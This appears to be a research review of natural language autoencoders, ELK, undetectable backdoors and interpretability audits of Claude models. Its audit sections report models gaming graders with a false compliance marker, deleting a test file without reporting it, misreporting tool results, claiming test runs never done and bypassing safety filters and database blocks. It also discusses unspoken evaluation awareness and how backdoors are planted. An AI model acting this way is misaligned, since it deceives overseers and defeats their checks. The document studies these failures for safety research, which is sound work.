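The training data can include cases where the diamond is safe or is stolen openly, but not cases where the theft is hidden, because nobody watching could label those correctly. The two reporters therefore have the same training error. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator has a lower training error because it copies their mistakes.

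Christiano and colleagues go through many remedies and look for a way in which human simulation could survive each one.

| Remedy | Objection |
|---|---|
| Have a person secretly tamper with the camera and then supply the true answer | The reporter could simulate someone who checks for every trick people know, and still miss tricks that no person would understand |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | Gradient descent may find knowledge that assisted people could acquire only at a much higher cost |
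| Penalize complicated reporters | Direct translation gets more complicated as the model's concepts move further from ours, while simulating a person doesn't |
| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating a person may be fast enough on the questions used in training |
| Penalize the use of results that the model computes late, such as the video | The model may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true |
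| Penalize answers that conflict across different situations | The reporter could learn to tell consistent stories |

In an example of the objection about late results, a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then decides whether to steal it. Before the robber decides, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not that it will be safe. A reporter that answers as early as possible would say "yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe, even if the robber goes on to steal it.

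The researchers reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one plausible case that defeats it, so their objections don't show that human simulation is the usual result of training. They also found the penalty on slow reporters harder to defeat than most remedies. A direct translator can reuse work that the model has already done, so it may well be faster than a human simulator if the training questions are hard enough. The researchers left open whether it would be.

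In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ELK ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe one family of proposals, close to an NLA, that rewards the reporter if another model can use its answers to guess the original model's activations. The reporter could hide information in its phrasing, so several proposals stripped out differences in wording and required answers to be consistent with one another. But the reporter could still convey the activations through its choice of false stories that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The wrong names in NLA descriptions that still help reconstruction may be a mild form of this.

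An NLA's training even starts by teaching the verbalizer to simulate, because it could do the warm start perfectly by recovering the text from the activation and imitating Claude's guess about it. Reinforcement learning also rewards information that Claude couldn't have guessed, but perhaps only slightly, since the last dozen tokens of a text already account for most of a typical FVE.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality and conditions it on that quality, so that in deployment researchers can ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar scheme, in which a reporter trains on judgments from evaluators numbered from worst to best, and people then ask for answers at a much higher number. It objected that the reporter may learn to predict what data with a given number looks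 like, and could behave badly when given a number that no real data would have.

### Backdoors that no efficient reader can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the decision on any application by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

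They prove two kinds of result. The first applies when people can only test the classifier on inputs. The company can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered classifier reverses its decision only if the application contains a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Someone who read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

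The other kind covers people who have all the weights and the training data, and it applies to two types of simple network. In the main example, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a random combination of the inputs, and training sets only the output weights. The company trains honestly on the bank's data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Moving an input a short way in that direction shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(z+\pi) = -\cos z$, all the hidden activations change sign, and so does the decision.

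Telling these weights from honest ones means solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. If $W$ stands for honestly trained weights and $\tilde W$ for weights with the backdoor, then for every efficient algorithm $A$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde W)=1]-\Pr[A(W)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

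where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$ as the size of the problem $n$ grows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption about the difficulty of finding hidden structure in random data.

Any efficient verbalizer can serve as $A$ when combined with a program that outputs 1 whenever the verbalizer's text reports a backdoor. The verbalizer will therefore report backdoors hardly more often in networks that have them than in networks that don't. Neither better training nor adding backdoored networks to the training data can change this. A printout of the weights is lossless, so it contains the backdoor, but no efficient reader could detect it.

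The theorem doesn't rule out reading backdoors in ordinary language models, which have many layers and whose first layer isn't random. It also doesn't cover reading activations while the network processes an input that the attacker has altered. A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, either by supplying the random numbers for training or by adding noise to every input. Adding noise works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

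In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to deep networks. They assume that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The total variation distance between honest and dishonest networks is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. So if $m$ is much smaller than $n$, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't do much better than guess. The dishonest network's accuracy is also at most that distance below the honest network's.

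Their backdoor is a secret vector that can be added to any input almost without changing the output, so an attacker can make two quite different inputs produce nearly the same output. Honestly trained networks of this type also have such vectors, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the dishonest trainer already knows one. The weights therefore contain hardly anything for a translator to miss, because the important difference is in what the trainer knows. This backdoor is less powerful than the bank's, since the attacker can't use it to choose the output.

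The defender's outlook is better if the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this attacker has to teach the network to recognize the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes the trigger about as well, so a trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install.

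Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but did no better than chance when it depended on a random key that makes learning cryptographically hard.

But the defender needs examples of inputs with the trigger, which the weights don't provide. The defender also gets another network that reacts to the trigger, not a description of it. So this result doesn't help much with the poisoned models whose trigger Astra never found, though it means no cryptographic barrier of this kind protects them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the separate possibility that a model can't put its own trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it.

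### Predictions about inputs nobody has tried

In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues showed that a simplified account of a network can fail on new inputs even without an attacker. They trained small transformers on nested brackets and code completion, then simplified their internal representations by keeping only a few dimensions or grouping similar activations. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on new structures, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training.

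Sometimes the original network handled the new structure correctly and the simplified one failed, and sometimes the reverse happened. The gap appeared even when the simplification method didn't depend on the training data. So a description of the simplified network could be clear and agree with the original in every ordinary test, but still give wrong predictions where they matter most. The short programs researchers have recovered from trained transformers could have the same problem.

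Activation readers haven't done well at this kind of prediction either. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Other methods of reading activations are similarly weak on the details of real conversations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also tested an Activation Oracle and the logit lens on the task in which a judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among slightly altered ones. The logit lens treats an activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the most likely next tokens. For Qwen, the oracle's answers closed 19% of the gap to a perfect score, the NLA closed 12%, and the logit lens closed at most 7%.

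### A secret missing from the NLA's training data

The best evidence that an NLA can go beyond its training data comes from an audit of a planted-trait model designed by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. This version was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that lists 52 things reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. It was then trained to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

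The researchers trained an NLA for this model on generic text, with none of the documents about the paper. They then applied it to nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. As training went on, the descriptions generally mentioned biases of reward models more often, and some named the Oxford study. These mentions also spiked about halfway through training, which the researchers can't explain.

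Next, they gave the NLA to an AI agent that could question the model. The agent had to find the root cause of the model's habits, which meant showing that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with the NLA could do this without access to any of the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained at the same layer on generic data didn't help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the habits.

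This result depended on the choice of layer. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

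The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the invented paper. This is a realistic setup, since a company auditing its own model could do the same. But the verbalizer may have decoded the idea of reward-model bias from the activation, or it may have decoded only chocolate and produced the rest from its own weights. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe would help distinguish these possibilities.

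The NLA also helped only in some situations. Agents that could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. Nor did it significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. The researchers had also expanded the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, so the exact success rates may be biased towards tools such as NLAs.

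### Reusing an NLA on fine-tuned copies

The audited Haiku had an NLA of its own, but auditors would often prefer to reuse an existing one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had noticed that their NLAs seemed to work on related models without studying this carefully. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured it for four released NLAs. For each target model they used 20 copies that had learned, through small adapters, to hint at a secret word without saying it. They compared the copies' activations with those of the original using

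$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between the copy's and the original's activation}}{\text{variance of the original's activations}}.$$

A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as a typical activation is from the average.

| Target model | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
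| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

Three of the four NLAs therefore lost little or no FVE. The increases may not mean the descriptions got better. The researchers divided every error by the variance of the original model's activations, so a copy whose activations vary less could score higher for that reason alone. Llama's NLA scored much lower on prompts about the secret, but it had started higher, so its FVE was still comparable to that of Qwen's NLA on the original Qwen.

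The size of the shift explains only part of the loss, since Gemma-3-27B also had a large shift and lost very little. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same base model as the Qwen in the table but was heavily retrained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, many of them code.

An auditor would easily notice a failure this severe from the FVE alone, but a good FVE doesn't guarantee that the text mentions what fine-tuning added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this on twelve copies of the same four models, each hiding the secret word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The unchanged verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although they had no information about it and the prompts gave none.

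In a control that makes this result much stronger, the researchers gave the three copies of each model the same text and looked only at that part of the transcript. The verbalizers' descriptions included the right copy's word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. If a verbalizer had only recovered the text and interpreted it as a reader would, its descriptions of all three copies would have been the same. So the descriptions conveyed information that was in the activations but not in the text, as a direct translation would. However, that information was only a single word, which the fine-tuning had made central to the model's behaviour.

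Broader traits are harder for an NLA to describe. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three copies of Qwen that had learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activation from each copy's and had the NLA describe the difference. An AI agent then used the descriptions to say what each copy had learned, and its answers scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. Agents that could only ask the models up to five questions scored 1.80, while those with an Activation Oracle scored 3.18 and those with a method that needs no training scored 3.55. Nearly every NLA description began with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing, so the agent often missed it.

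A difference between two activations is unfamiliar to an NLA because it lacks whatever all of the model's activations have in common. The researchers therefore trained two NLAs further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word. They trained on six copies and tested on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the shares for the other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and almost all of the gain came from copies whose word the NLA had already named occasionally.

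## What translated activations have shown about deployed models

An auditor who tests an NLA on a model with a secret word can check the NLA's description against that word. Descriptions of a commercial model's activations are harder to check, because nobody knows everything the model has learned or why it gave a particular reply. Researchers can check them only indirectly, for example by seeing whether a description leads to something they can verify without the NLA. Anthropic has used NLAs this way in audits of new Claude models since Opus 4.6.

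### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Two findings by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the word "vodka" didn't cause the switch. When they ran an NLA over the conversation, its descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

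They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The right language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that this could come from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

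This is probably the most convincing use of an NLA on a commercial model, because the guess was specific and could easily have been wrong. But the training examples may not have caused the switching, which retraining without them would test. Anthropic says in its summary for general readers that they did cause it, but the paper calls them only corroboration. The model may also have had no belief about the user. Training on such examples could have just made it more likely to write Russian after certain cues, and an NLA might describe that tendency in much the same words as a belief.

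The researchers also used NLAs to study "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer although its calculations kept giving the right one (for example, 48 instead of 24). In this case, they already suspected before using NLAs that the model had memorized problems with wrong answers.

### A tool that gave the wrong result

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

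The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and used it instead of the tool's number. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had detected the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than a feature for 92 from the tool's output. Attribution graphs and NLAs work very differently, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

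The graph shows where 491 came from, but not whether the model meant to mislead. The lack of earlier references to deception is weak evidence that it didn't, since NLA descriptions often leave out information that the activation contains.

### Reasoning about a grader

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April 2026, describes a training task that an early version had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about grading, but the NLA described the variable as a "compliance marker" meant for checkers, and some of its descriptions also covered what the grader was likely to check.

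The script confirms that the model broke the rule and added a false label. But the label's purpose is easy to guess from its name, so the verbalizer could have recovered the name from the activation and guessed the purpose from that. Anthropic didn't test whether any reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The descriptions translated from its activations referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, and some expressed worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

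Anthropic looked for supporting sparse-autoencoder features and found one for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. It still trusted the NLA because the theme came up so often, and suggested that its sparse autoencoders might be too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the comparison can't expose a false description if a matching feature counts in favour of the description and a missing one doesn't count against it. The prompt had also stated that most of the reward came from passing tests, so the verbalizer may have picked up the subject of grading from it.

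A third case shows how hard it is to combine the two methods. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model planned to have the user add it instead. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, while the NLA's text described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic's explanation is that the model was bypassing the filter but saw nothing wrong with doing so. This explanation fits both results, but neither method confirms it.

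### Measuring unspoken suspicion

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Claude models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test, and they may also represent it as one internally without writing this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had an NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. The grader had to ignore descriptions that only mentioned a task's format, such as an exam question in chemistry. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the language model's grades.

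Even rare grading errors matter when one description in 50 is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random, it would flag

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$$

of transcripts by mistake. In practice it must make far fewer false positives, because the method flagged less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

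The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor, but this estimate came from only 50 transcripts, so the true floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Noise could explain the rates just above 5%, but it is unlikely to explain the 26% rate.

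Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers made three comparisons in which the belief should become stronger or weaker:

- They compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness was low in real use, even in conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to bypass safeguards.
- They recorded how activations change when a prompt tells the model that it is in a test, then added this direction to the model's activations or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations.
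- They had Claude make the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

These results make it very unlikely that the NLA mentions tests at random, but they are weaker evidence about what the model believes. If researchers add a direction for "this is a test" to an activation, an NLA that can read the direction should mention a test whether or not the model has concluded anything. An NLA could also recover the gist of an exam question and infer on its own that it comes from an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation. The flagged conversations give this view some support, since they resemble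 safety tests but seldom triggered the measure.

They also considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but the model could then notice clues it had missed the first time or answer dishonestly. They acknowledge that a linear probe might work as well as an NLA.

### Where the measure falls short

In one of the 16 evaluations, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model didn't blackmail Kyle and never wrote that it suspected a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

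Over the whole evaluation, however, the NLA measure showed awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did. Sampling is part of the reason. If a suspicion takes up 1% of a long response, a sample of 50 random tokens misses it about 60% of the time. But the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it. So if a concept is missing from the descriptions, the model may still have been using it.

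The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in 200 mentioned a test, independently of the others, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag 22% of transcripts, and sampling 200 would flag 63%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

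For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the activation just before each of the model's turns instead of activations at random tokens. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation, it found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in its automated audits, mostly unspoken, and couldn't classify another 9.4%. It found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of internal Claude Code use, or 0.3%. However, Anthropic notes that the false-positive rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes. A linear probe for evaluation awareness also correlated only weakly with the NLA results, so at least one of the methods must often be wrong or measuring something else.

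Anthropic also examined whether such awareness changes behaviour. It saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness, but misaligned behaviour increased moderately when it suppressed directions related to testing in an early version of the model. The increase suggests that behaviour may look somewhat better in tests than in real use, though this evidence comes from steering, not from the NLA.

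### Audits from June to September 2026

NLAs take too much compute to run on everything, so later audits use them mainly on transcripts that other methods have flagged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that probes that need little compute checked every transcript during most of the later training. An AI investigator with an NLA then examined the worrying ones, with instructions to look for places where the model's internal representations didn't match its stated reasoning. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) describe similar searches, with people reviewing the results.

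| Model | What it did | What the NLA's text suggested | What the transcript confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Split a web address into pieces after a filter had blocked it | It was deliberately getting round the filter | The split address |
| Mythos 5 | Described an image that wasn't there | It represented the description as invented | The image was missing |
| Mythos 5 | Ended an exhaustive search after one tool call | It thought its token budget was nearly gone | 2.43 million tokens remained |
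| Opus 5 | Counted a receipt twice and left out the note it had planned to add | It expected a lenient grader | The note was missing |
| Opus 5 | Got round a block on deleting rows from a database | It thought the user had approved | The user never had |
| Mythos 5.1 | Reported results from test runs | It knew it had never done them | It had no tool for running code |

The transcripts show what the models did, but not what they represented while doing it. The descriptions of the token budget and the user's approval are the most puzzling because they contradict the conversation. Either the model misrepresented the situation internally or the NLA confabulated, and the transcript would look the same in either case. An auditor could try to tell which happened with the token budget by editing the description to say the model has plenty of tokens, steering the model with the edit, and checking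 whether the search continues.

Searching for mismatches also tends to collect the NLA's errors, since an invented description will often disagree with what the model wrote. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real hidden motive and the NLA reveals 15 of them, but it also invents one in 5% of the other 980. The investigator would then report 64 cases, only 15 of them (23%) real. These numbers are hypothetical, and the NLA sections of the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards give no error rates from which to calculate the true share.

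Anthropic warns against treating NLA text as a reliable record of a model's thoughts. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and ruled out sabotage, while the NLA's text described it as weighing sabotage and treating the company as an adversary. Anthropic didn't accept these descriptions at face value, because a conversation about the model's autonomy could have been enough to prompt them. The same caution should apply to less alarming descriptions. For example, the NLA attributed the decision to stop after a long programming session to tiredness, an explanation a reader might expect anyway.

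Anthropic followed up its NLA findings better in its work on graders. In a different version of Mythos 5, NLAs found frequent unspoken awareness of grading in some coding tasks, and linear probes supported this. Most of it was a passive expectation of being graded, but sometimes the model seemed to choose its actions to satisfy the grader. Anthropic then studied the effect on behaviour, which it hadn't done for Mythos Preview, and found evidence that the awareness influenced some superficial habits of communication. Researchers could use the NLA to form a hypothesis and then test it by other means. The NLA was similarly useful in the audit of the planted-trait Haiku, where agents without training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one.

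Many of these findings describe models at an earlier stage than the ones customers use. The Russian replies came from early versions of Opus 4.6, and the activations in the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cases came from early training snapshots. These findings are useful to a developer who can still correct the training, but an auditor of the released model would have to examine it separately.
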